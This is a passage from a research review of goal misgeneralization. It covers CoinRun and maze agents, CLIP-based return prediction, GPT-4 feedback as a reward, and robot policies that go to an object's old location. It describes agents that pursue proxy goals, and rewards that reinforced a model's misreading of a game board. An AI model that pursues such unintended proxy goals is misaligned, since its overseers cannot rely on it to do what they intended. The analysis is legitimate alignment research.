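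The maze results are much weaker. The fine-tuned agent reached 36.13% of the expert's success rate in Maze I and 40.95% in Maze II. It had trouble even in the training environments, where it scored 75.47% and 64.18%, so some of its test failures are probably capability failures.

Kim and colleagues do not report a proxy score like Abdel Sadek and colleagues', such as how often InstructRL or ARP reached the right-hand end of the CoinRun level or the corner of the maze without the target. We therefore can't tell how many of InstructRL's failures came from pursuing the wrong goal and how many came from getting lost or dying against an unfamiliar background.

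### A blue gem and a red line

Kim and colleagues also tested whether their agents could follow instructions that had not appeared in training. In one CoinRun test, they replaced the coin with a blue gem at a random position and changed the sentence to "The goal is to collect the blue gem." InstructRL scored 63.99%, compared with 77.05% for ARP with frozen CLIP and 79.06% with fine-tuned CLIP. Fine-tuning made no clear difference in this test, since the gap between the two ARP scores is well within the variation between runs.

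InstructRL also received the new instruction, but it never had to use instructions during training. ARP's policy receives a return instead of the words. CLIP can compute this return for any instruction, so the policy doesn't need to understand a new word when the instruction names a new object.

Oddly, ARP with frozen CLIP scored almost 14 points higher with the gem than with the coin it had trained on. CLIP may recognize the gem more easily, or the two sets of levels may differ in difficulty. The example command for the gem test on Kim and colleagues' code page uses the levels where they collected the demonstrations, though the published scores may come from a different command. Comparing agents within the gem test is safer than comparing gem scores with coin scores.

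The gem was also the only target in its levels, so an agent that pursued any collectable object would do well whatever the instruction named. A level with both a gem and a coin would show whether the agent was using the instruction to choose between them.

Maze III contains a yellow gem, a red diagonal line and a red straight line, and the agent must reach the diagonal line. According to Kim and colleagues, the agents had trained only on the yellow diagonal line from Maze II. InstructRL scored 21.21%, and ARP scored 33.33% with frozen CLIP and 38.38% with fine-tuned CLIP.

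Both ARP agents clearly did better than InstructRL, but their scores are low for a choice between three objects. An agent that always reached one of the three at random would succeed about a third of the time, and the ARP agents' raw success rates are at most 33.33% and 38.38%. They may have recognized the right line but often failed to reach it, or they may have been poor at telling which object was correct. Counting how often they touched each object would help to separate these explanations.

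The training data for Maze III is also slightly uncertain. The code page lists a training environment with a red line and a yellow gem, which would have taught the agents to prefer the line's shape over the colour yellow. But the page links to the same dataset for Maze II and Maze III, so this may be a labelling error.

### Goal images and a robot arm

Kim and colleagues also built versions of InstructRL and ARP that use an image of the target instead of a written instruction. InstructRL receives the goal image alongside the current screen, while ARP computes its reward by comparing the CLIP vectors of the two. With goal images, ARP did better than InstructRL in all three test environments. ARP with a written instruction performed about as well as ARP with a goal image, and better than InstructRL with a goal image, even though the goal images contained information about the test environments.

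This comparison suggests that ARP's advantage does not require language. Both goal-image agents received the same picture of the target, but one got it as an extra input and the other as a reward that changed during the episode. A goal image can differ from level to level, so InstructRL's difficulty is probably not limited to constant inputs. In training, a picture of the coin in its usual place may still add little to what the current screen shows.

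Kim and colleagues then tried the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a red cup. They recorded 100 demonstrations with the cup placed within 80% of the table's area, and tested the arm with the cup in the remaining 20%. The baseline received no instruction and was a world model, which learns to predict how a scene will change. The world models learned their image features from the task, so CLIP's reward was the only pretrained image-text component in the comparison.

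Frozen CLIP gave no clear improvement over the baseline in training or testing. Fine-tuned CLIP raised success in the test area from 20.37% to 50.93%, averaged over four seeds with 500 test episodes. Kim and colleagues think frozen CLIP failed because picking up a cup requires finer control than playing the games.

Unfamiliar images could be another reason. *GenRL* (2024) tested LIV, a pretrained image-text model intended for robots, by using it to provide rewards for simulated kitchen tasks without fine-tuning it on them. LIV's average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.20 across four learning methods, compared with 0.76 for GenRL's own method. A general image-text model may need some training on a robot's own images before its similarity scores are useful.

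The cup test is also weaker evidence about goals than CoinRun. The cup's position varied in training, so no single place could serve as a proxy for it. An arm that misses a cup in a new part of the table may have learned the right goal but not how to reach that far. The rise from 20% to 51% could therefore be an improvement in capability.

### Where the improvement comes from

Kim and colleagues conclude that ARP mitigates goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun results partly support this, but both agents encode the screen with M3AE, so ARP's advantage comes from the return and from being trained to use it.

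Unlike InstructRL's agents, ARP's agents also get help during the test. At every step, CLIP measures how well the screen matches a sentence that correctly names the target. This is useful if someone can write that sentence, but it is closer to giving the agent the goal at test time than to having it learn the goal from ambiguous demonstrations.

InstructRL's failures are more relevant to what a pretrained encoder does by itself. They suggest that a frozen image-text encoder and a correct instruction are not enough to make an agent reliably go for the coin. But without a randomly initialized version of InstructRL for comparison, we can't tell whether the M3AE encoder made the agent less likely to learn the proxy goal.

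The measurement ARP relies on can also be wrong. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports that cosine similarity often gives high rewards to behaviour that doesn't match the instruction, and that these false positives harm learning more than missed rewards do. In CoinRun, a coin on an unreachable platform could match the instruction as closely as a coin directly ahead.

Newer models might do better. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* found that larger CLIP models gave significantly better rewards for a simulated humanoid, and Kim and colleagues used only one fairly small CLIP model for the games. Kim and colleagues' results show only what 2023 methods achieved with the image-text models of that time.

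### Later work

Searches up to October 2026 found no replication of the CoinRun or maze results and no studies that repeated the tests with newer image-text models. Later work has applied related methods to other tasks. For example, *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) describes a reward model that uses a separate instruction for each stage of a robot task, such as assembling furniture.

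The closest recent evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which use much larger pretrained backbones. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) changed the scene or the instruction and recorded what the robot policy π0.5 did, not just whether it succeeded. The policy followed a familiar behaviour from its training in 69% of 381 attempts and followed the change at least approximately in 27%. After excluding two kinds of change for which the familiar behaviour could still be correct, the paper found that the policy followed a familiar behaviour in 87% of the remaining 291 attempts.

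Some of these tests separate choosing a target from reaching it. When the researchers moved an object by 10 centimetres, the policy followed it. When they swapped two objects, the policy often went for the object now in the familiar place. In nine further tests, they swapped the objects and shifted them slightly, and each time the policy followed the wrong object to its new position. Its vision was good enough to find an object that had moved, but it chose its target by location. In CoinRun, a better encoder could likewise help an agent avoid obstacles on its way to the right-hand end of the level.

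Varying the instructions in training does not necessarily solve the problem, because a policy can connect a word to the wrong thing. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot policy, GR00T-N1.6, whose training data paired the word "red" with a downward movement. When the red object was at the top, the policy tended to move down anyway. It chose correctly in 100% of tests with spatial instructions but only 5% of those with colour instructions, where guessing would give 50%.

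*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) proposes a remedy that, like ARP, changes what guides the policy at test time. It strengthens the influence of the visual target and suppresses the direct route from instruction to familiar movement. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) instead changes the training so that visual cues no longer reveal the task. It also reports that model architectures trained on the same data can differ in how readily they learn these shortcuts, so the choice of pretrained model may matter even when the demonstrations are ambiguous.

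## Pretrained against from-scratch weights in the same agent

The closest available comparison of pretrained and random starting weights in the same agent comes from Kim and colleagues. They replaced the fine-tuned CLIP model that supplies ARP's reward with a smaller image-text transformer, which they trained from random weights with the same two losses. We found no study that makes such a swap in a policy's own encoder and then moves the target.

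| Environment | Reward model | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Fine-tuned CLIP | 90.28% ± 1.59 | 72.36% ± 3.48 |
| CoinRun | From scratch | 77.08% ± 1.04 | 62.48% ± 5.32 |
| Maze I | Fine-tuned CLIP | 75.47% ± 2.33 | 36.13% ± 0.78 |
| Maze I | From scratch | 18.87% ± 5.87 | 32.52% ± 2.71 |
| Maze II | Fine-tuned CLIP | 64.18% ± 3.62 | 40.95% ± 2.97 |
| Maze II | From scratch | 22.51% ± 9.78 | 37.62% ± 8.73 |

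These are expert-normalized scores with standard deviations. All six are lower with the from-scratch reward, and Kim and colleagues conclude that pretraining is crucial to making the rewards effective. It is harder to tell whether pretraining also made the agent more likely to pursue the right target, because an agent that plays worse collects fewer coins regardless of its goal.

### What the swap changed

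The policy probably kept its pretrained M3AE encoder. Kim and colleagues used M3AE in all experiments unless they noted otherwise, and their description of this experiment mentions only a new source of rewards. Their code page doesn't confirm this, since it doesn't list a from-scratch version. If so, both agents had the pretrained encoder and any help it gave in pursuing the coin.

The swap changed the model's size as well as its starting weights. The new transformer is smaller than CLIP, though Kim and colleagues don't give its size. It learned only from the 500 or 1,000 expert runs for each game, whereas CLIP had also been pretrained. A larger from-scratch model might have done better, or it might have overfitted such a small dataset.

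All the demonstrations for a game come with the same sentence, so the from-scratch model compares every frame with the same text vector, and its reward is effectively a learned function of the screen. Nothing in its training specifically links the word "coin" to the picture of a coin, while CLIP may already have learned that link from captions. If ARP moves towards a displaced coin because of that link, the from-scratch agent should collect fewer displaced coins than we would expect from its general skill.

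Reward quality also differs. In a workshop version of the paper, Kim and colleagues report that agents generalized better as the rewards improved. A reward can be poor because it tracks the wrong object or because it fluctuates from frame to frame. A fluctuating reward gives the policy target returns unlike those in the demonstrations, which could disrupt its moves even in familiar levels.

### Separating competence from goal choice in CoinRun

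Both goals lead to the coin in training, so the fall in score from 90.28% to 77.08% there reflects a loss of competence.

The test score fell by about 10 points, from 72.36% to 62.48%. If each score averages three runs, as in the main comparison, the difference is about 2.7 times its standard error. The training score also fell, by 13 points, so we should expect some decline in the test even if the agent's goal stayed the same. The lower test score therefore isn't clear evidence that the pretrained reward made the agent better at pursuing a displaced coin.

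Dividing the test score by the training score roughly corrects for competence. The result is 0.80 with fine-tuned CLIP and 0.81 with the from-scratch reward. By this measure, moving the coin lowered both agents' scores by about the same proportion.

A simple model shows what this ratio might mean. Let q be the agent's chance of getting past the obstacles, g the share of levels in which it goes for the coin, and c the chance that it touches the coin by accident when it is only running right. The training score is then about q, and the test score is about

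q[g + (1 − g)c].

Dividing one by the other removes q and leaves g + (1 − g)c. This equals 1 for an agent that always goes for the coin and c for one that never does.

We can estimate c from the always-right script, which collected 55.5% of coins in *CoinRun*. Accidental coins would then account for 0.555 × 90.28 ≈ 50 points of the test score with fine-tuned CLIP and 0.555 × 77.08 ≈ 43 points with the from-scratch reward. Subtracting them leaves an excess of about 22 points with fine-tuned CLIP and 20 from scratch. This small gap may not reflect a difference in goals, because the excess in the model is q·g·(1 − c), which still depends on competence. Solving for g gives 0.55 with fine-tuned CLIP and 0.57 from scratch.

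This arithmetic is only illustrative. The coin-blind rate, c, comes from another study, in which levels could last 1,000 time steps, compared with 500 in Kim and colleagues' study. The rate may also be too low for a skilled agent, but a higher rate would further narrow the gap between the two excesses. That gap is 9.88 − 13.20c points, which is 2.6 at c = 0.555 and zero at about c = 0.75.

The result depends much more on the assumption that an agent picks up accidental coins in proportion to how well it plays. If an agent that ignores the coin took 55.5% of coins however badly it played, the excess would be 17 points with fine-tuned CLIP and only 7 from scratch, which would suggest that pretraining has a large effect on the agent's goal. The proportional assumption is probably more accurate, because an agent that dies early cannot touch a coin further on. However, a clumsy agent that doubles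 back might touch some coins that a smoother runner would miss.

Training and test scores are also divided by the success rates of different experts, but this matters little in CoinRun. The paper doesn't report the training expert's success rate, though its training scores are consistent with 96%. The test expert's rate is likely 99.5%. If these rates are right, correcting for the difference would raise the ratios from 0.80 and 0.81 to 0.83 and 0.84.

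A more serious problem is that the training score may not reflect the agent's competence in the test levels, which have new layouts and backgrounds as well as displaced coins. The from-scratch reward might generalize less well to new backgrounds than CLIP does. Testing the agents in new levels with the coin in its usual place would separate this effect from that of moving the coin, but Kim and colleagues do not report such a test.

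The two ratios are also uncertain. The standard error of their difference is about 0.05, so the results are compatible with a real difference of 0.1 in either direction.

### Pretraining without training on the game

Frozen CLIP is a useful third case because it is pretrained but has no training on the game, while the from-scratch model is trained only on the game. The table applies the same arithmetic to both models and to an agent that Kim and colleagues trained without return prediction. That agent hardly responded to the quality of its reward.

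| Reward model | Training | Test | Test ÷ training | Excess over accidental coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 90.28% | 72.36% | 0.80 | 22.3 points |
| From scratch | 77.08% | 62.48% | 0.81 | 19.7 points |
| Frozen CLIP | 89.58% | 63.32% | 0.71 | 13.6 points |
| Fine-tuned CLIP, no return prediction | 92.01% | 56.28% | 0.61 | 5.2 points |

The agents with frozen CLIP and from-scratch weights had almost the same test score, but the one with frozen CLIP played much better in training, so its score dropped more when the coin moved. The difference between their ratios is a little over twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not strong evidence with so few runs.

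If the difference is real, training the reward model on the game improved goal choice more than pretraining it on captioned images did. This is surprising, because the demonstrations don't show which goal is correct. Fine-tuning might have helped CLIP because it already linked coins to the word "coin", but the from-scratch model started without that link.

One possible explanation is that frames near the end of a run tend to show both the coin and the end wall, so a model that learns to give these frames higher rewards may respond partly to the coin. Erratic movement could also explain the result. The from-scratch agent did 15 points worse in training than the agent without return prediction but 6 points better in the test, so its return probably affected its moves. Those moves may have taken it towards the coin, or just off the usual path, where it hit more coins by accident.

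### Higher scores in the test mazes

In both mazes, the from-scratch agent scored higher in the test than in training. The ratio of test score to training score was 1.72 in Maze I and 1.67 in Maze II. This ratio cannot exceed 1 in the simple CoinRun model, so the model's correction for competence doesn't work here.

The different denominators may be part of the reason. If the from-scratch agent had the same raw success rate in both versions of Maze I, the test expert would have to succeed only 58% as often as the training expert to produce the published scores. A lower rate is plausible, because finding cheese anywhere in a maze is probably harder than always going to the same corner. But the gap would be large, and Kim and colleagues do not report the maze experts' success rates.

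The test mazes may also have been easier for a weak agent, because randomly placed cheese is often closer to the start than the usual corner is. An agent that wanders, or gets stuck after a few turns, is more likely to reach nearby cheese. Its higher score would then reflect shorter paths rather than a better goal.

Shorter paths are a less likely explanation in Maze II, where the line is also placed randomly during training. The scores there vary widely between runs, and the 15-point rise is only about twice its standard error. An agent heading for the yellow gem can also succeed by accident if the red line is on its route. Langosco and colleagues excluded mazes where the agent had to pass through the line to reach the gem, but Kim and colleagues do not mention doing this.

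Comparing the two agents within the test avoids the problem of different denominators. Fine-tuned CLIP's advantage in the test was 3.6 points in Maze I and 3.3 points in Maze II, compared with 57 and 42 points in training. The 3.3-point difference is smaller than its standard error. The pretrained reward made the agents much better at the training mazes but hardly helped when the target changed.

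We would see this result in Maze I if the more competent agent used its skill to reach the corner. It would miss most of the displaced cheese, while a wandering agent would find some by accident, and both could end up with about a third of the expert's success rate. Pretraining would then have made the agent better at pursuing the proxy goal. But the CLIP reward might instead have become unreliable in the test mazes and left the agent lost. A proxy score for each agent would help distinguish these explanations.

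### The same coin score with different goals

The CoinRun test scores also fit more than one explanation. The table shows made-up outcomes for 100 test levels that would roughly match the published scores.

| Agent | Takes the coin | Reaches the end without it | Dies or gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 72 | 15 | 13 |
| From scratch, less competent | 62 | 12 | 26 |
| From scratch, less drawn to the coin | 62 | 25 | 13 |

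In levels where it neither dies nor gets stuck, the agent with fine-tuned CLIP takes the coin 83% of the time. The less competent from-scratch agent takes it 84% of the time, so its goal is essentially the same. The from-scratch agent that is less drawn to the coin takes it 71% of the time.

The training results favour the competence explanation. If the training expert's success rate was 96%, the agent trained with fine-tuned CLIP failed in about 13% of training levels, and the agent trained with the from-scratch reward failed in about 26%. If only the goal had changed, the from-scratch agent would have to survive in unfamiliar levels as well as the CLIP agent, despite failing twice as often in training. That seems unlikely, although a smaller change in goal could have accompanied the loss of competence.

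A test of the encoder itself would replace M3AE with the same network starting from random weights. The from-scratch agent might need more demonstrations or longer training to reach the same score with the coin in its usual place. If both agents did equally well on new levels with the coin in that place, but one ran past a displaced coin more often than the other, that would be much better evidence that pretraining had changed the goal.

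## Language models as the source of the goal or as the agent

A pretrained language model can affect an agent's goal without being part of the agent. In one maze experiment, GPT-4 compared recordings of an agent's behaviour, and the researchers turned its choices into a reward. The agent's own network had no pretraining. In other experiments, the language model was the agent and picked each move, so what it had learned from text could influence its behaviour directly.

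### GPT-4 as a judge of maze runs

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used the maze game from Langosco and colleagues and placed the cheese randomly in a region around the top right corner. They tried region sizes from 1 to 10. For each size, they trained an agent with PPO for 50 million time steps, then paused training.

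The researchers first asked GPT-4 Turbo how the agent's goal might fail to carry over to other settings. They collected 300 runs from the training mazes and gave GPT-4 samples as text. Each sample contained the maze as a grid of numbers (1 for a wall, 0 for an open path, 2 for the starting point and 10 for the cheese) and a list of the agent's steps. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's response included the problem that training did not distinguish the cheese from its location. The responses also listed other possible problems, such as larger mazes and moving walls, but the researchers acted only on the location of the cheese.

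The researchers then placed the cheese anywhere in the maze, sent the paused agent through these mazes and kept 158 runs. The agent reached the cheese within 50 steps in 46% of them. The researchers paired runs from mazes of the same size, which gave 1,800 pairs, and had GPT-4 choose the better run in each. GPT-4 picked the second run in 56% of pairs and the first in 43%, which suggests that the order affected its choice. To correct for this, they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

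The next step was to train a *reward model*, a small network that assigns a reward to each step of a run. If S₁ and S₂ are the total rewards it gives to two runs, the predicted probability that GPT-4 prefers the first is

exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)).

A run whose total is 2 points higher than its rival's therefore has an 88% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the rewards so that these probabilities match GPT-4's choices as closely as possible. When the trained reward model predicted a clear winner in the validation pairs, it agreed with GPT-4 at least 95% of the time, but it missed nearly half of the clear winners. These pairs are a fairly easy test, because only one of the two runs had to come from a maze outside the model's training set.

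Finally, Nait El Barj and Sautory put the agent back in its original mazes for another 25 million steps. They replaced the game's reward R with

R′ = λ·R_LLM + (1 − λ)·R,

where R_LLM comes from the reward model. With λ = 1, the agent learned only from the reward model. A comparison agent trained for all 75 million steps on the game's own reward.

With λ = 1, the agent earned more reward than the comparison agent in the test mazes for seven of the ten region sizes (2 to 7, and 9) and the same reward for the other three. The gain was largest at size 4. In the training mazes, the agent always earned the maximum reward, so the new reward had not made it less competent there. With λ = 0.5, the improvement disappeared for regions smaller than 4.

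With a region of size 1, GPT-4's reward made no difference, even with λ = 1. The cheese is always in the corner at that size, so GPT-4's reward can't separate the two goals any better than the game's own reward. Larger regions include some mazes where the cheese is a short way from the corner, and in those mazes a learned reward can favour one goal over the other.

The test results appear only in a chart, and the researchers mention no repeated runs with different seeds. A gain at size 9 but not at 8 or 10 could easily be variation between runs. The researchers also report average reward but not how often each agent went to the corner and missed the cheese.

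### What the researchers told GPT-4

GPT-4 read in the first prompt that the mouse earns its reward by reaching the cheese, and in the second that the goal was to reach the cheese and to keep doing so in other mazes, so it did not have to work out what the reward was for. The result is therefore no evidence that a language model shown only ambiguous training runs would pick the cheese over the corner as the intended goal.

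The language model's main independent contribution was noticing the ambiguity, though the prompt had asked for ways the goal might fail. A short script could have done much of the judging. The text marked the cheese with a 10 and listed the agent's steps, so checking whether the route ended at the cheese required no knowledge of mice or mazes. If successful runs were spread evenly over the maze sizes, about half the pairs contained one run that reached the cheese and one that didn't.

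GPT-4 correctly judged whether the agent had reached the cheese in only 77% of 100 examples, half of them successful, where guessing would give 50%. When it tried to solve 50 mazes itself, it solved only 10%, and those all needed three moves or fewer. Nait El Barj and Sautory take this as a promising sign that a model can supervise a task it cannot do. That seems fair for this maze, though a comparison with a reward model trained on a script's choices would have shown whether GPT-4 added anything beyond a noisy success check.

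The 158 runs also came from mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, most of which are distinguishing levels. The reward model trained on these mazes, though the agent never did. Some of the improvement may come from that extra information, and the study can't separate this effect from that of GPT-4's pretraining.

The method uses GPT-4 only during training, so any improvement in the test mazes must come from the policy that the agent learned. This makes the method more relevant to learned goals than ARP, the agent that receives a CLIP-based return throughout the test.

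### Prompted models with goals of their own

A language model can also perform a task directly from examples in its prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues, each about evaluating an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3. The model was supposed to ask the user for the value of each unknown and then give the answer.

Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly but asked needless questions when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6", it answered 8. The intended goal was to compute the expression with as few questions as possible, and the proxy was to ask at least one question before answering. The ten examples fit both goals, but the prompt also included an instruction that resolved the ambiguity, which was to give the value once all the variables were known.

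So pretraining on a very large amount of text did not rule out a proxy goal, even though the model had the arithmetic skill to achieve the intended one. But the example is from 2022 and involves no reward training, since the ten dialogues were in Gopher's prompt and did not change its weights. It also lacks a from-scratch comparison, and a network with random weights could not have attempted the task from a prompt. We can't tell from this example whether pretraining makes such proxies more or less common.

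Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a much newer model, GPT-OSS-20B, in grid worlds. The model received the whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square. Swapping the start and the goal, reflecting the grid or rotating it made no significant difference to its performance. We would want the same behaviour from a CoinRun agent, but this model was not trained in grids where the goal was always in one place, so its training did not encourage it to use location as a proxy for the goal.

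It did show an attraction to keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key.

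Unlike Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents, GPT-OSS-20B had not been trained in levels where keys were scarce. Its preference probably came from pretraining, later general training or the prompt, which explained what keys and doors do. A pretrained model may therefore start with proxy goals that an agent trained from scratch would have to learn.

### Rewarding a wrong reading of the board

To compare these models with CoinRun agents, we would need to train one with reinforcement learning while the target stays in a fixed place, then move the target and record which goal the model pursues. Searches up to October 2026 found no study that does all three. Brown and Young come close, but their maze agents were small convolutional networks.

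Studies of games mostly report scores. In *G1*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, on several puzzle games. The player slides numbered tiles to merge equal ones in 2048, matches pairs of tiles in Shisen-Sho, and exchanges neighbouring tiles to make rows of three in Swap. A move earned +1 if it merged or matched tiles and −1 if it didn't. The G0 models were trained by reinforcement learning alone, while the G1 models first imitated answers from a stronger model that had received a correct description of the board.

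| Player | 2048 | Shisen-Sho | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 701 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 246 | 1.9 | 0.02 |
| G0 | 759 | 12.8 | 0.05 |
| G1 | 1070 | 17.5 | 0.78 |

In the game 2048, reinforcement learning raised the original model's score from 246 to 759. But Chen and colleagues inspected the model's answers and found that it had stopped using the screenshot and was moving at random. Before training, it had misread the board and reasoned incorrectly, but with only four possible moves, it often merged some tiles anyway and received +1. The reward reinforced the misreading along with the move. Random play scores 701, so most of the improvement came from the model no longer playing worse than random.

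I would call this a capability failure more than goal misgeneralization, because the trained model doesn't competently pursue any goal. The mechanism is still relevant to CoinRun, because a pretrained model's ability to recognize objects does little to prevent goal misgeneralization if the model gets the same reward in training when it ignores them.

Shisen-Sho gave the opposite result. The model had to name the coordinates of two matching tiles, and a wrong reading of the board rarely produced a valid match. During training, it began to list each tile with its position, and these lists became more common before the reward went up. When success depends on seeing correctly, reward training can improve how a model uses what it sees. When Chen and colleagues added a separate reward for describing the board accurately, the descriptions improved faster, but the game reward did not.

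None of these scores measure the model's goal, because the rules that earned reward in training also applied in the evaluation. Suppose every square tile in training had been yellow and every round tile blue. A model could score well by matching either shape or colour, and only a board with yellow circles would show which it used. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) goes further by training an 11-billion-parameter image-and-text model on one rule of a card game or navigation task and testing it on another. Reinforcement learning generalized better to the new rule than imitation did. But the paper also measures success and accuracy, so a wrong answer could come from following the old rule or from failing to apply the new one.

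### Robots that return to the old place

Robot experiments come closer to the CoinRun test in which the coin is moved. The standard LIBERO benchmark of simulated tasks keeps objects in nearly the same positions in training and testing, so a model can use a remembered location as a proxy for the object. *VLA-RFT* (2025) reports that a vision-language-action model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning succeeded more often than the original model when objects in LIBERO were displaced. The results are success rates, so they don't show where the arm went when it missed.

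*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also found that a robot policy trained with reinforcement learning did much better than one trained by imitation when objects were in new positions or moved during an episode. But the positions varied in training too, as in Kim and colleagues' cup test, so the gain is best read as an improvement in skill. The benefit may not extend to different tasks, since *π_RL* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved performance on similar tasks but did not carry over well to new objectives.

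*AgenticRoboRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest improvement. They trained a 9-billion-parameter language model as a planner to command a separate robot policy. On LIBERO-PRO tasks with swapped objects or changed targets, its success rate rose from 18.1% to 65.1% after imitation and 71.0% after reinforcement learning. However, they trained and tested on the same altered tasks, with different starting states, so the changes were not new to the planner. On a second benchmark with changes absent from training, reinforcement learning added 7.0 points when the lighting changed but only 2.2 when the object layout changed, the smallest gain of the seven categories.

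Recording where the arm goes gives much better evidence about the model's goal. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* recorded where the gripper first closed for six vision-language-action models. After the researchers swapped the requested object with another, five models almost always closed the gripper at the requested object's old location. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

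The researchers then kept the scene the same but asked for a different object. Three models still went where the scene's original task had required, so the new request hardly affected them. The other three, all from the π family, mostly went to where the requested object had been during its own training task. Models with large pretrained backbones therefore showed two different proxy goals. The models had learned the tasks from demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show what reward training would have done.

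Training data may matter more here than the size of the backbone. *RageVLA* (2026) describes a policy with 0.21 billion parameters that kept most of its success rate when its target moved up to 28 centimetres along one axis, while π0.5 lost almost all of its success rate at that distance. The policy was trained on varied object layouts and received object positions separately from the instruction. Both changes could have helped, but varying the layout also works for an agent trained from scratch in CoinRun.

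## Pretrained encoders under changed appearance

Most comparisons of pretrained and from-scratch encoders test whether an agent still works when the scene looks different, for example when a robot's table has a new texture or a road is dark and wet. A pretrained encoder prevents a near-total collapse in performance in some of these tests, but an encoder trained from scratch does better in others. Hardly any of these tests can show which goal the agent learned.

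### Walking in front of a video

Yuan and colleagues built PIE-G, an agent with a frozen ImageNet encoder. They tested it mainly on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks such as making a two-legged figure walk. They trained the agent in the standard scene, then tested it on the same task with a moving video as the background. In the hardest setting, the videos changed quickly and the ground disappeared from view.

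The rival agents trained their encoders from scratch on randomly altered images. In the hardest setting, PIE-G outscored the best rival by an average of 55% across six tasks. The gain was about 2% in two tasks, 47%, 59% and 95% in three others, and 127% in the last. With milder videos, a rival had a higher mean score than PIE-G in four of the six tasks, though two of those differences were tiny.

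PIE-G differs from the methods it was compared with in more than the encoder's starting weights. The method with the most similar learning algorithm lacked PIE-G's stronger image alterations. PIE-G also recalculates some normalization statistics from the test images, which helps it adjust to them. Yuan and colleagues built a version with the same architecture and frozen random weights, but used it to compare learning speed, not performance with new backgrounds.

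Fine-tuning the encoder made it less robust. In the walking task, the score against the hardest backgrounds fell from 600 to 455. Replacing the ImageNet weights with CLIP's made little difference in that task, so training on captions does not seem to have been necessary for the improvement.

### A cube in new colours

In the largest of these studies, *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) trained encoders on images of the robot itself. The encoders came from 240 variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers (ten in this case) and reconstruct the image from them. The researchers froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies on top of them by reinforcement learning. The policies controlled a robotic finger that had to reach a cube or push it to a given position.

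Träuble and colleagues trained the encoders on simulated images with eight cube colours and the policies with only four of those colours. They then tested the policies with the other four colours, with colours new to the encoder, with a sphere instead of a cube, and on a real robot.

When a sphere in a familiar colour replaced the cube, every policy still got within 5 centimetres of it on average. When the sphere's colour was also new to the encoder, almost 70% of policies got that close. On the real robot, about 80% of 50 policies came within 5 centimetres of a green or blue cube, but the researchers had chosen these policies because their encoders did well on a test of generalization.

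In that test, a small network learned to predict facts such as the cube's position from the encoder's output, and the researchers measured its errors on unfamiliar images. Encoders that did well generally produced policies that performed better under similar changes. The test is therefore a simple way to choose an encoder, but it measures only whether the cube's position is available to the policy, not whether the policy pursues the cube.

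The main results compare pretrained encoders with one another and include no agent trained from scratch, so they cannot show how much pretraining helped. The cube's position was also random throughout training, so a policy could not succeed by going to a fixed place.

### Two opposite results for agents that plan

A *model-based* agent learns to predict the outcome and reward of each action, and uses these predictions to choose actions or train its policy. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) tested two such agents, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. They replaced most of each agent's usual encoder with a frozen pretrained one and compared the result with the original agent, which learned its encoder from scratch.

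The researchers used ten tasks involving movement, robot arms and collecting objects in a simple 3D world. The pretrained encoders included CLIP and DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million uncaptioned images. In most tasks, the researchers trained the agents on 80% of the possible colours, sizes or arrangements of objects and tested them on the other 20%.

The encoder trained from scratch had the highest average score on the held-out variations, and the pretrained encoders did not speed up learning. Autoencoders trained on images from the tasks themselves also did worse than learning from scratch, so unfamiliar images cannot fully explain the pretrained encoders' lower scores.

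Schneider and colleagues suspect that pretrained features leave out information needed to predict reward. In a pendulum task, agents whose encoders made larger errors in predicting reward tended to have lower task scores (a correlation of −0.66), while errors in predicting the next state were much more weakly correlated with scores (−0.22). The from-scratch encoders also placed states with similar rewards closer together. This helps an agent earn reward, but it would not favour the coin in CoinRun, because the end wall predicts reward equally well.

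Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) argued in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that these tests were too mild, because the agents had already seen the same kinds of change in training. They gave DreamerV3 a CLIP or DINOv2 encoder and froze it, fine-tuned the last quarter of its layers, or fine-tuned all of it. The comparison agent learned a convolutional encoder from scratch.

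In one task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and bring it to a green sphere. With new objects in positions just outside the training area, the from-scratch agent still did best, and the average drop in return across all agents was only 4.7%. When the table changed from light to dark wood, the from-scratch agent's return fell by 106%, making it worse than random actions. The agent with a partially fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder had the smallest drop, at 28%.

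The second task was simulated driving. The agents trained in clear daylight, and the tests added fog, rain and darkness.

| Encoder | Drop in milder conditions | Drop in severe conditions |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 79% | 87% |
| DINOv2, frozen | 6% | 33% |

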